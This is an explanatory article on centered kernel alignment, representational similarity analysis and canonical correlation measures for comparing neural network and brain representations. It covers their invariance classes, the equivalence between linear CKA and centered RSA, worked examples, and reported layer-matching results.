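# Choosing the Kernel, Distance and Invariance Class in CKA and RSA

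## How CKA and RSA turn activations into a similarity score

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) measure how similarly two neural systems respond to the same inputs. The systems may be two artificial neural networks, two layers of one network, two brain regions, or a network and a brain. Each method takes both systems' activity on those inputs and returns a single number.

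RSA comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) presented it in *Representational Similarity Analysis* as a way to connect measurements of brain activity with behavioural data and computational models. CKA grew out of machine-learning work on kernels, which are functions that score the similarity of two data points. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) used it to compare neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, partly to learn whether two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights develop similar internal responses, and which layers correspond across networks. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams describes linear CKA as the de facto standard in machine learning and cites a review that found well over 30 similarity methods in use.

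CKA and RSA each refer to a family of formulas. Anyone who reports a CKA or RSA score has chosen how to compare pairs of stimuli within a network and how to compare the resulting tables across networks. These choices determine which differences between the networks don't affect the score.

### Two networks without matching units

Suppose a researcher shows the same n pictures to two image classifiers and records the activations of one layer in each. If the layers have p and q units, the recordings form an n × p matrix X and an n × q matrix Y. Each row holds the layer's activations for one picture, or stimulus, and each column holds one unit's activations across all the stimuli. Such a matrix is called a *representation*.

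The rows of X and Y match up, since row 5 of both belongs to picture 5, but the columns don't, because unit 7 of the first network has no specified counterpart in the second. If p and q differ, the researcher can't even subtract Y from X. Equal widths don't solve this, because the numbering of units within a layer is arbitrary. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they compare a model's units with single-cell recordings or voxels (the small volume elements of a brain scan). Researchers can try to estimate a mapping between units, but *Representational geometry* notes that this is often difficult and generally requires a separate experimental data set.

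CKA and RSA avoid the mapping by first comparing stimuli with one another within each system. They then test whether pictures that evoke similar activity in one network also do so in the other. Comparing every pair of n pictures gives one n-by-n table per network, regardless of the number of units. Both tables have the same pictures along their rows and columns, so their entries correspond. The tables no longer show what each unit did.

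### From activations to an RSA score

RSA fills the table with dissimilarities. The result is a *representational dissimilarity matrix*, or RDM, written D. In the basic form that *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* sets out, the matrix is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, where each stimulus meets itself. A common choice of dissimilarity is the squared Euclidean distance between two rows of X:

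```
D_ij = ‖x_i − x_j‖² = sum over units u of (x_iu − x_ju)²
```

Because of the symmetry and the zero diagonal, only the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal carry information. That makes 6 numbers for 4 stimuli and 499,500 for 1,000. The standard procedure strings these entries out into a vector v(D) and compares the two vectors:

```
RSA(X, Y) = s_out( v(D_X), v(D_Y) )
```

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher et al., 2023), a survey of such measures, separates an inner similarity function, which fills the matrix, from an outer one (s_out above), which compares the two matrices. Researchers can choose both. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used Pearson correlation for the inner function and Spearman's rank correlation for the outer, and also suggested Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances for the inner. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix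 similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot et al., 2020) adds the accuracy of pairwise decoders to the inner options, and lists cosine similarity, Pearson correlation and two rank correlations for the outer function. All of these outer functions ignore the overall size of the dissimilarities. They do so because dissimilarities typically lack units, so a model of the brain can predict their ratios or order but not their actual values.

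The cosine is the outer function that links RSA to CKA. For two matrices M and N of the same size it is

```
cos(M, N) = Σ M_ij N_ij / ( √(Σ M_ij²) · √(Σ N_ij²) )
```

with each sum running over all i and j. This is the ordinary cosine of the angle between two vectors, applied to matrices unrolled into long lists.

### From activations to a CKA score

CKA fills the table with similarities, computed by a kernel k that takes two activation patterns and returns a number. The resulting *kernel matrix* K has entries K_ij = k(x_i, x_j). With the linear kernel, k is the dot product and K = XXᵀ. Kornblith and colleagues also tried the RBF kernel, a Gaussian function of the distance between two patterns.

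The next step is *centering*. Let **1** be a column of n ones and let C = I − (1/n)**11**ᵀ. Multiplying K by C on both sides subtracts the mean of each row and column and adds back the overall mean, which would otherwise be subtracted twice, so every row and column of CKC sums to zero. For the linear kernel, CXXᵀC = (CX)(CX)ᵀ, so centering the kernel matrix is the same as subtracting each unit's average activation before taking dot products. Without this step, a unit that outputs 10 for every stimulus would add 100 to every entry of K, even though its output doesn't help distinguish the stimuli. Two networks with large constant baselines would then look similar just because of those baselines.

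CKA compares the two centered matrices through a statistic called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, and then divides out the scale:

```
HSIC(K_X, K_Y) = tr(K_X C K_Y C) / (n − 1)²

CKA(K_X, K_Y) = HSIC(K_X, K_Y) / √( HSIC(K_X, K_X) · HSIC(K_Y, K_Y) )
```

Here tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The formula is less exotic than the name. Centering twice has the same effect as centering once (CC = C), so tr(K_X C K_Y C) equals tr(CK_XC · CK_YC). For symmetric matrices that trace is just the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The factors of (n − 1)² cancel in the ratio, and what remains is

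```
CKA(K_X, K_Y) = cos( C K_X C, C K_Y C )
```

HSIC started out as a test statistic. Arthur Gretton and co-workers devised it in 2005 to decide whether two sets of variables are independent, and for some nonlinear kernels a population value of zero does imply independence. The linear kernel supports a weaker reading. Kornblith and colleagues show that if the columns of X and Y already have mean zero, then

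```
tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²
```

where the double bars on the right stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The left side compares stimulus-by-stimulus tables. The right side takes every unit of X with every unit of Y, computes the dot product of their activations over the stimuli, and adds up the squares. Linear HSIC is therefore the total squared covariance between the units of one network and the units of the other, and linear CKA is zero exactly when no unit in X covaries with any unit in Y. It reaches one when the two centered kernel matrices are proportional. The identity also saves computation when stimuli far outnumber units, because YᵀX has only q times p entries.

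HSIC depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation in X quadruples K_X and therefore HSIC. The denominator of CKA removes this dependence. Statisticians knew the linear version of CKA as the RV coefficient long before neural-network researchers used it. Klabunde and colleagues pass on the advice to use a debiased estimator of HSIC for small samples, especially when a layer has more units than there are stimuli, which is common with wide layers.

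### Which changes leave the score alone

Multiply X by some matrix T on the right and you get a new representation, XT, of the same stimuli. A measure s is *invariant* to a set of such transformations if

```
s(XT, YT′) = s(X, Y)
```

for every T and T′ in the set, chosen independently for the two networks. The full set of transformations that leave a measure's scores unchanged is its *invariance class*. A measure with a given class can't tell X from XT, and no amount of data will change that.

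In Klabunde and colleagues' account, the researcher first decides which representations should count as equivalent, then looks for a measure that is invariant to exactly the transformations connecting them. The decision depends on the case. Rotating an ordinary hidden layer may seem harmless, but some word embeddings have axes that run between named opposites such as "bright" and "dark", and rotating them destroys the meaning of those axes.

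The survey lists six groups of transformations that recur in the literature. The last two columns below show how each group affects, in general, the distances between activation patterns and the angles between them, measured from the origin.

| Transformation | Effect on X | Distances | Angles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation | Reorders the units | Same | Same |
| Rotation (reflections included) | XQ, where QᵀQ = I | Same | Same |
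| Isotropic scaling | Multiplies all entries by one positive number | Scaled by that number | Same |
| Translation | Adds the same vector to every row | Same | Changed |
| Invertible linear map | XM, where M is square and has full rank | Changed | Changed |
| Affine map | An invertible linear map followed by a translation | Changed | Changed |

Three of these groups are nested. Every permutation is a rotation, because a permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so its columns are orthogonal unit vectors and PᵀP = I. Every rotation Q is an invertible linear map, because Qᵀ is its inverse. The converses are false. Rotating two axes by 45 degrees mixes two units, so it isn't a permutation. Doubling the activity of one unit while leaving the others unchanged is invertible, but it changes distances and so isn't a rotation.

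A measure that is invariant to all invertible linear maps is also invariant to rotations and permutations, so it can distinguish fewer pairs of networks than a measure that is invariant only to permutations. A larger invariance class makes a measure coarser, and whether that helps depends on whether the differences it ignores matter to the question.

Most of the invariance class of CKA and RSA follows from their first step, computing an n-by-n matrix from the activations, because a transformation that leaves this matrix unchanged can't change the score. In linear CKA, a rotation Q turns the matrix XXᵀ into XQQᵀXᵀ, which equals XXᵀ. Isotropic scaling by α multiplies the matrix by α², but the cosine cancels this factor. Centering removes translations. An invertible linear map M, however, gives XMMᵀXᵀ, and the score can change because MMᵀ is generally not a multiple of the identity.

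RSA with squared Euclidean distances and a cosine comparison has the same invariances, because rotations and translations preserve distances, and the cosine again cancels the scale. Yet the two procedures usually give different scores for the same pair of networks, so choosing an invariance class narrows the choice of procedure but doesn't determine the score.

### When the two methods coincide

The disagreement between these two versions comes down to the centering step. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, starts from a kernel matrix K and defines dissimilarities by

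```
D_ij = K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij
```

With the linear kernel this is the squared Euclidean distance, as one sees by expanding ‖x_i − x_j‖² into x_i·x_i + x_j·x_j − 2x_i·x_j. Williams omits the proof of what follows for lack of space, but it takes only a few lines. Let g be the column vector of the diagonal entries of K. Then the definition in matrix form is

```
D = g1ᵀ + 1gᵀ − 2K
```

Now center both sides. The matrix C subtracts the mean from any vector it multiplies, and a vector of ones minus its mean is zero, so C**1** = 0 and **1**ᵀC = 0. The first two terms vanish, which leaves

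```
CDC = −2 CKC
```

The same holds for the second network. In the cosine of the two centered RDMs, the two factors of −2 multiply to 4 in the numerator, and the denominator also contains a factor of 4. They cancel, and

```
cos( C D_X C, C D_Y C ) = cos( C K_X C, C K_Y C ) = CKA(K_X, K_Y)
```

So linear CKA is RSA with squared Euclidean distances, centered RDMs and a cosine comparison. The score is the same whether the researcher starts from similarities or dissimilarities, provided the two are related as above.

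Williams credits the algebra to Dino Sejdinovic and co-workers, who published essentially the same result in 2013 in work on hypothesis testing, and says that neuroscientists and deep-learning researchers had overlooked or underrated the connection. Linear CKA had also been reached from the RSA side. Two dissimilarities that involve the same stimulus share that stimulus's measurement noise, so the entries of an estimated RDM are correlated. Diedrichsen and colleagues corrected the cosine for those correlations, using ordinary squared distances, and obtained the RV coefficient, which is linear CKA.

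The equivalence extends beyond the linear case. For the RBF kernel, the matching dissimilarity is 2 − 2k(x_i, x_j), which rises with distance and levels off. If the RDMs instead use unsquared Euclidean distance, centering them and taking their cosine gives the squared distance correlation, another measure of dependence between two sets of variables.

Williams points out that error bounds on the number of stimuli needed for a good CKA estimate now also apply to centered RSA, and that statistical inference methods built for RSA carry over to CKA.

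Much of RSA in practice falls outside the result, though, because typical implementations compare raw, uncentered RDMs. The difference can be large. Williams gives a case with three stimuli in which linear CKA is 0 and uncentered RSA is about 1/3. A single unit per network is enough to build such a case. If the first network responds to the three stimuli with 1, 1 and −2, and the second with 1, −1 and 0, both sets of responses average zero and their dot product is zero, so linear CKA is 0. The squared distances for the pairs (1,2), (1,3) and (2,3) are 0, 9 and 9 in the first network and 4, 1 and 1 in the second. Their cosine is 18/54, or 1/3. According to Williams, no arrangement of three points in two dimensions gives a lower uncentered score, so 1/3 represents complete dissimilarity on that scale.

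Williams thinks one might reasonably call this inflation undesirable, but he does not recommend that everyone center their RDMs and says the question needs more research. Anyone who does center them has to keep the whole matrix, because the diagonal of CDC is generally not zero and discarding it, as is usual, breaks the equivalence. Pearson correlation cannot replace centering, since it subtracts one overall mean rather than working row by row and column by column. The result also does not cover Spearman's rank correlation, which the original version of RSA used and which Williams sets aside as difficult to analyse mathematically.

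### A four-stimulus example

A very small case makes these choices easy to check by hand. Take four stimuli: a photograph of a dog, a drawing of a dog, a photograph of a car and a drawing of a car, in that order. Define two response profiles across them:

```
a = (1,  1, −1, −1) / 2
b = (1, −1,  1, −1) / 2
```

A unit with profile a responds differently to dogs and cars but identically to photographs and drawings. A unit with profile b does the reverse. Both profiles have mean zero and length one, and their dot product is zero.

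From these come three representations. A = [a] has only the dog-car unit, B = [b] has only the photograph-drawing unit, and AB = [a b] has both. The linear kernel matrices of A and B are

```
             1   1  −1  −1                    1  −1   1  −1
K_A = 1/4 ·  1   1  −1  −1       K_B = 1/4 · −1   1  −1   1
            −1  −1   1   1                    1  −1   1  −1
            −1  −1   1   1                   −1   1  −1   1
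```

and their squared-Euclidean RDMs are

```
        0  0  1  1                 0  1  0  1
D_A  =  0  0  1  1        D_B  =   1  0  1  0
        1  1  0  0                 0  1  0  1
        1  1  0  0                 1  0  1  0
```

Diedrichsen and colleagues use the same two groupings of four conditions, {1,2} against {3,4} and {1,3} against {2,4}, as rival models in one of their simulations.

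The kernel matrices are already centered because a and b have mean zero, but the RDMs are not. Every row and column of D_A has mean 1/2, so centering subtracts 1/2 from each entry, turning the zeros into −1/2 and the ones into 1/2. The result is −2K_A, which matches the derivation.

Dot products and squared distances both add up over units, so K_AB = K_A + K_B and D_AB = D_A + D_B. AB places the four stimuli at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. Rotating that square by 45 degrees gives two new units with profiles (a + b)/√2 = (1, 0, 0, −1)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 = (0, 1, −1, 0)/√2. The first responds only to the dog photograph and the car drawing, and the second only to the other two stimuli. Neither unit resembles those in AB, but the kernel matrix and the RDM do not change. Doubling the dog-car unit instead, to get [2a b], is an invertible linear map but not a rotation. It stretches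 the square into a rectangle and changes the kernel matrix to 4K_A + K_B. No linear map turns A into B, since multiplying a by a number never produces b.

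## The case for ignoring any invertible linear map

Doubling the dog-car unit in the four-stimulus example turns AB into [2a b] and changes the kernel matrix. But the network's behavior stays the same if the next layer's weights on that unit are halved, because that layer's weighted input is then unchanged.

The same repair works for every invertible linear map. Suppose the next layer computes f(XW), where W is its weight matrix and f a nonlinear function. Replace X by XA and W by A⁻¹W:

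```
f( (XA)(A⁻¹W) ) = f( X(AA⁻¹)W ) = f(XW)
```

If a layer's activations X are multiplied by an invertible matrix A, the next weight matrix can absorb the change, so nothing downstream changes. A similarity score meant to reflect what a layer makes available to the rest of the network should therefore be the same for X and XA. Kornblith and colleagues present this argument and credit it to Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, but reject its conclusion. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, add that a layer's output typically does pass through an affine map before the network uses it again.

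A second reason is that anything that can be read out linearly from X can be read out equally well from XA, and vice versa. A linear readout predicts some quantity for each stimulus, such as whether it shows a dog, as a weighted sum of the units, Xw. The weights A⁻¹w give the same predictions from XA. Raghu and colleagues define a unit as the vector of its n responses and a layer as the subspace of n-dimensional space that its units span, which makes X and XA the same layer. Two layers with p linearly independent units each span the same subspace exactly when an invertible linear map connects them.

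The argument relies on two idealisations. It assumes that the compensating network exists within the same architecture, which may not be true. A layer of rectified units, whose outputs are never negative, can't produce XA if XA has negative entries. Exact compensation also assumes that no noise enters between the layers. If A shrinks one direction a thousandfold, the next layer has to amplify it a thousandfold, along with any noise. This noise matters less in a digital network than in a brain.

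### How canonical correlation analysis works

The standard measure with this invariance is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which the statistician Harold Hotelling published in 1936. It proceeds as follows:

1. Subtract each unit's mean activation.
2. Choose weights w for the units of X and v for the units of Y so that the weighted sums Xw and Yv correlate as strongly as possible across the stimuli. Call this correlation ρ₁.
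3. Find the next best pair of weighted sums, requiring each to be uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own network. This gives ρ₂, which can't exceed ρ₁.
4. Continue until there are p correlations, where p is the width of the narrower layer.

The canonical correlations can be computed directly. If the units of X are linearly independent, *whitening* X gives Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), whose columns are uncorrelated and have length one. Whitening Y in the same way gives Q_Y, and the canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_YᵀQ_X, the factors by which this matrix stretches space along its principal directions. For any invertible A, XA spans the same subspace as X, so its whitened version differs from Q_X only by a rotation, which leaves the singular values, and therefore the canonical correlations, unchanged.

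There are two common ways to reduce the list to one number, with q for the width of the wider layer:

```
mean CCA          =  (ρ₁ + … + ρ_p) / p

mean squared CCA  =  (ρ₁² + … + ρ_p²) / p  =  ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖² / p
                  =  √(q/p) · CKA(Q_XQ_Xᵀ, Q_YQ_Yᵀ)
```

Raghu and colleagues used the mean canonical correlation. Kornblith and colleagues show that the mean squared canonical correlation is linear CKA on whitened activations, apart from a factor that equals one when the layers have the same width. For the squared version, choosing between CCA and linear CKA therefore means deciding whether to whiten the activations first.

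AB and [2a b] have a CCA score of 1 and a linear CKA score of 0.86. The single-unit representation A also has a CCA score of 1 with AB, because CCA divides by the smaller width and AB contains A. Raghu and colleagues saw this as a problem. If a 50-dimensional layer is compared with two 200-dimensional layers that both contain its 50 dimensions, CCA returns the same correlations for both, even if the other 150 dimensions are noise in one layer and useful in the other.

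### Truncation, weighting and regression

Their remedy, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), first uses a singular value decomposition to split each layer's activity into uncorrelated directions, ordered by variance. It keeps the top directions that together explain 99% of the variance, discards the rest as probable noise, and runs CCA on what remains. Their experiments gave some evidence that most directions are dispensable. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, projecting a 512-unit layer onto its first 25 SVCCA directions barely changed the network's accuracy.

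Morcos and colleagues kept all the directions but replaced the plain mean with a weighted one. Let h₁, h₂, … be the canonical variables of X (the sums Xw from step 2, scaled to length one), and let x₁, x₂, … be its units. Projection-weighted CCA is

```
Σ α_i ρ_i / Σ α_i ,   where   α_i = Σ over units j of |h_i · x_j|
```

The weighted mean gives a canonical variable more weight if it accounts for more of the original activity. A test of this weighting used artificial layers of 200 units and 2,000 data points, in which some dimensions held a shared signal and the rest held weaker, independent noise. As the share of signal dimensions fell, the plain mean increasingly underestimated how much the layers had in common. The weighted mean barely changed, and SVCCA was between the two.

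Morcos and colleagues compared five networks that had learned the true CIFAR-10 labels with five that had memorised randomly shuffled ones. Projection-weighted CCA showed that the later layers were more similar to one another in the first group than in the second. Cosine and Euclidean distances between the raw activations didn't reveal this difference. Morcos and colleagues take this as a point in favour of ignoring linear maps, but those distances aren't invariant to rotation, so the comparison can't show that a measure has to ignore anything beyond rotation.

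*Linear regression* is the one-sided member of the family. It fits every unit of X as a weighted sum of the units of Y and reports the fraction of variance explained:

```
R² = 1 − min over B of ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²  =  ‖Q_YᵀX‖² / ‖X‖²
```

Applying an invertible linear map to the predictor Y does not change R², since the fitted weights B absorb it. Applying one to the target X generally does, because stretching one direction of X increases that direction's share of the variance to be explained. Swapping X and Y also changes R². Regression is very close to projection weighting, because Kornblith and colleagues prove that squaring the dot products and the correlations in the projection-weighted formula gives exactly R².

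A small example shows how far each variant departs from the original principle. Let c = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2 be a third profile, which has mean zero and length one and is orthogonal to both a and b. We compare X = [ta b] with Y = [a c] for different values of t. The two layers share only the dog-car dimension.

| Measure | t = 1 | t = 5 | t = 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean CCA | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
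| SVCCA, 99% threshold | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Projection-weighted CCA, weights from X | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Projection-weighted CCA, weights from Y | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Regression, predicting X from Y | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Regression, predicting Y from X | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Changing t applies an invertible linear map, so a measure that ignores all such maps must give the same value across its row, whichever layer is stretched. Only mean CCA does this. The other constant rows would vary if we stretched Y instead. At t = 200, SVCCA discards b as noise and gives a perfect match. Raghu and colleagues saw a mild version of this effect with batch normalisation, which rescales units. It slightly lowered the SVCCA similarity between a layer and the one before it, because it changed which directions made up the 99% of variance that SVCCA keeps.

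The people who argued that the scale of a direction is irrelevant soon used scale to decide which directions matter. This is sensible if directions with small scale are mostly noise, but the weight-compensation argument doesn't justify it.

### Why all sufficiently wide layers get the same score

Kornblith and colleagues' main objection is a theorem. Let X and Y be n × p matrices, both of rank n, which requires at least as many units as stimuli. Let s be any measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps of its first argument. Then for every third representation Z,

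```
s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z)
```

The proof constructs a map that turns X into Y.

1. Suppose first that p = n. Then X and Y are square matrices of full rank, so both have inverses. Set A = X⁻¹Y. This A is invertible, and XA = Y.
2. If p > n, the n rows of X are linearly independent but don't fill p-dimensional space. Add p − n further rows that span the directions orthogonal to them. The enlarged matrix X′ is square and invertible. Do the same to Y to get Y′.
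3. Set A = X′⁻¹Y′, which is again invertible. Then X′A = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation read XA = Y.
4. By invariance s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z), and XA is Y. ∎

The proof doesn't depend on CCA, so another formula with the same invariance won't help. Whatever the data, a trained layer and a layer with random weights get the same score, as long as both have full rank.

For measures that center the activations, the collapse comes one unit earlier, because n responses that sum to zero have only n − 1 degrees of freedom. With four stimuli, three units are enough. Take

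```
G = [10a   b   c]        H = [a   10b   c]
```

In G the dogs lie far from the cars, and whether a picture is a photograph or a drawing makes little difference. In H it's the other way round. But multiplying the three units of G by 1/10, 10 and 1 gives H, so all three canonical correlations are 1 and mean CCA is 1, a perfect match. Linear CKA is 201/10,002, or about 0.02.

With three independent units and four stimuli, every labelling of the stimuli, even an arbitrary one, has a perfect linear readout. Both layers therefore allow a linear readout of dog against car and of photograph against drawing, but these shared readouts give no information about the networks and can't justify the score of 1.

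This matters in practice because wide layers are common. A convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 65,536 units, counting each position separately, which is more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Kornblith and colleagues find it somewhat unnatural that a similarity measure could require more examples than the network had for training.

### What it takes to escape the theorem

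The most direct reply is to use more stimuli. This preserves the invariance, but the score remains unreliable when n is just above the threshold. Suppose X consists of random responses unrelated to Y. Each whitened column of X is then a random direction in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and the squared length of its projection onto the q dimensions spanned by Y averages q/(n − 1). This average is the expected mean squared CCA for unrelated layers. With 256 units in the wider layer, it is 1 at 257 stimuli, 0.5 at 513 and still 0.1 at 2,561.

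Convolutional layers can supply extra rows without more images. Raghu and colleagues treat each image position as a separate data point and only the channels as units, so a layer with a 16 × 16 grid turns 1,000 images into 256,000 rows. In text, every token (a word or piece of a word) can similarly serve as a stimulus. With 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences, Kornblith and colleagues found that CCA did well at matching corresponding layers across Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The extra rows from images are not independent, however, because neighbouring positions cover overlapping patches of the image. Treating positions as data points also restricts the linear maps that the comparison ignores to those that mix channels but not positions. The positions must then correspond across the two layers, which Raghu and colleagues say they naturally do only when comparing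 versions of the same layer.

The second reply is to truncate the representation. If SVCCA reduces a wide layer to a few dozen directions, the theorem no longer applies, but the score then depends on the truncation threshold. Kornblith and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on convolutional networks, and none revealed the layer structure.

Ridge regularisation does something similar gradually. It adds a penalty κ to the CCA problem that discourages large weights. Write λ for the variance of a layer along one of its principal directions, up to a constant factor. In the sum of squared correlations, each direction then carries the factor

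```
λ / (λ + κ)
```

This is close to 1 when λ is much larger than κ and close to 0 when λ is much smaller. At κ = 0, ridge CCA is ordinary CCA. As κ grows in both networks, a suitably normalised version approaches linear CKA. If κ grows in only one network, a differently normalised version approaches linear regression. Ridge CCA therefore spans the range between the two camps, and someone has to choose κ. Kornblith and colleagues object that cross-validation takes a lot of computation and that sample size would bias the resulting estimate. They add that a penalty which improves a mapping between two networks on new data makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous.

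Truncation and ridge both give up the invariance that motivated CCA. Only adding stimuli preserves it, and CCA needs more of them than stricter measures do. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, tested this on two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They computed the distance between the networks' last layers before average pooling, using increasing numbers of images and repeating the calculation on reshuffled data. They used distances that ignore permutations, rotations or all invertible linear maps, and a partly whitened distance that falls between the last two. The distance that ignores all invertible linear maps is the arccosine of mean CCA, so its results apply directly to CCA.

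Distances with looser invariance needed more images per unit to settle. Williams and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because a more flexible alignment can match more of the accidental structure in a small sample. Ignoring only rotations doesn't remove the problem in very wide layers. When they counted every position in every channel as a unit and allowed rotations to mix them all, the distance was still rising at 10,000 images, the entire test set. Restricting the rotations to channels made it settle sooner. The experiment covers one pair of networks and one dataset, but the chance level of q/(n − 1) gives reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere. With a 256-unit layer and a few hundred images, even two unrelated networks would produce a high CCA score.

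## The case for ignoring only rotations and overall scale

For any invertible A, the weights A⁻¹W undo the effect of multiplying a layer's activations by A, but training may never reach those weights. Kornblith and colleagues argue that gradient descent, the usual training method, responds differently to stretched and unstretched activations, so a similarity score should ignore rotations and isotropic scaling but not other linear maps.

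### Stretching changes what the next layer learns

A single training step shows the difference. Let w be the weights that a unit in the next layer places on the activations X, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to w. With learning rate η, gradient descent changes w by −ηg. Now replace X by XA and w by A⁻¹w, which leaves the output as it was. By the chain rule the gradient becomes Aᵀg, so

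```
the step gradient descent takes:             −η Aᵀ g
the step that would keep the outputs equal:  −η A⁻¹ g
```

These agree for every g only if Aᵀ = A⁻¹, which makes A a rotation. If A is a rotation multiplied by a number α, they differ by a factor of α², which a different learning rate can correct. For any other A, the two networks compute the same function before the step but generally compute different functions after it. Rotations and overall rescalings, including combinations of the two, are therefore the only maps that make no difference to plain gradient descent.

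In the four-stimulus example, shrinking the photograph-drawing unit of AB to a tenth gives [a 0.1b]. If the next layer learns a linear readout by gradient descent on a least-squares loss, each step multiplies the remaining error along a direction by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is 1 for a and 0.01 for 0.1b. If training stops early, after ten steps with η = 0.5, the dog-car error has fallen to 0.1% of its starting value, but 95% of the photograph-drawing error remains. With AB, both errors fall to 0.1%.

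Kornblith and colleagues argue that scale affects training. They cite established results for linear models and infinitely wide networks, and they see the popularity of batch normalisation as another sign. Rotating the activations, however, leaves the distribution of training trajectories unchanged if the distribution of initial weights is rotationally symmetric, as it is with independent Gaussian weights.

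This argument is about learning, but researchers mostly compare trained networks. Once the weights are fixed, a noise-free network can use 0.1b as well as b. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, a popular optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight separately, is sensitive to rotations too, so the same reasoning applied to Adam would support a smaller invariance class.

The rest of the case depends on two empirical claims. The first is that the large *principal components*, the uncorrelated directions along which a layer's activity varies most, recur in networks trained from different random starting weights. Kornblith and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-10 test images on the first two components of an intermediate layer in two separately trained networks and found similar arrangements. Euclidean distances between images depend mainly on the large components, so these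 distances recur too.

The other claim is that distances between activations carry useful information. Style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another, and perceptual losses, which score image quality, both use these distances successfully. A measure that ignores every invertible linear map discards this information. It gives the same score whether two networks share only their largest components or only their smallest.

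A measure that ignores rotations and the scale of each unit must also ignore every other invertible linear map, because every invertible matrix is a rotation, then a separate rescaling of each axis, then another rotation.

### How linear CKA weights each direction

Linear CKA keeps the scale information by weighting directions according to their variance. Assume that X and Y are centered, and split their kernel matrices into eigenvectors:

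```
XXᵀ = Σ λ_i u_i u_iᵀ          YYᵀ = Σ μ_j v_j v_jᵀ
```

Each u_i is a response profile of length one across the stimuli, and λ_i is the variance of X along it, up to a constant. The v_j and μ_j do the same for Y. Since the trace of u_iu_iᵀv_jv_jᵀ is (u_i·v_j)², multiplying the two sums and taking the trace gives

```
linear CKA        =  Σ_i Σ_j λ_i μ_j (u_i·v_j)²  /  ( √(Σ λ_i²) · √(Σ μ_j²) )

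mean squared CCA  =  Σ_i Σ_j (u_i·v_j)²  /  p
```

where p is again the width of the narrower layer. Both formulas add up the same squared overlaps. CCA counts them all equally, whereas CKA multiplies each by the variance of both directions.

In wide layers, CCA's unweighted overlaps sum to n − 1 regardless of the data, so CCA can't distinguish one pair of representations from another. Linear CKA still can, because its weighted sum depends on which profiles have high variance.

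For AB and [a 0.1b], the eigenvectors are a and b in both layers. The eigenvalues are 1 and 1 in the first and 1 and 0.01 in the second. All canonical correlations are 1, so CCA is 1, but

```
linear CKA = (1·1 + 1·0.01) / ( √2 · √1.0001 ) = 0.714
```

Removing b would give 1/√2, or 0.707. For linear CKA, then, shrinking a unit to a tenth of its scale is almost the same as deleting it. Whether that's reasonable depends on how much noise the next stage adds.

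### Matching layers across random seeds

Kornblith and colleagues backed their argument with a test that did much to establish CKA. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds, with an average accuracy of 89.4%. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted a success if the two were at the same depth. They excluded the output layer, so random guessing among the remaining nine would succeed about 11% of the time.

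| Measure | Layers matched correctly (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 |

The HSIC result supports ignoring overall scale. Linear HSIC lacks CKA's normalisation, so it gives higher scores to layers with large activations. Dividing out the scale raised the accuracy from 22.2% to 99.3%.

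A score of 1.4% is well below chance, so something must have biased mean CCA towards the wrong layers. Differences in width are a likely cause. The first layers have 16,384 units, counting each position separately, and the last one in the test has 64. With 50,000 training images, the chance level of mean squared CCA, q/(n − 1), is about 0.33 when one of the layers is among the widest, and about 0.001 when both have 64 units. A narrow layer can therefore score higher with a wide layer that doesn't correspond to it than with its counterpart.

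If so, much of CCA's failure came from having too few images for such wide layers, and the invariance itself was less to blame. CCA's good results on Transformers, with many thousands of tokens as stimuli, fit this reading. The networks were ten English-to-German translation models, each with an encoder of 12 equally wide sublayers. Chance was about 8%, and every measure beat it comfortably. Kornblith and colleagues recorded the activations at four points within each sublayer:

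| Recorded after | CCA, mean squared (%) | Projection-weighted CCA (%) | Regression (%) | Linear CKA (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer normalisation | 87.8 | 88.5 | 78.1 | 78.6 |
| Channel-wise scaling | 87.8 | 88.9 | 83.7 | 95.6 |
| Attention or feed-forward step | 95.3 | 96.1 | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| Residual addition | 95.2 | 87.0 | 36.9 | 73.6 |

CCA did better than linear CKA at three of the four points. The exception is the paper's strongest evidence that scale carries information. Channel-wise scaling multiplies each unit by a learned number. This is an invertible linear map, so CCA's result must be the same in the first two rows, whereas linear CKA's improved by 17 points. The learned scales differed between attention and feed-forward sublayers in a way that recurred across networks, and only CKA showed the resulting checkerboard pattern.

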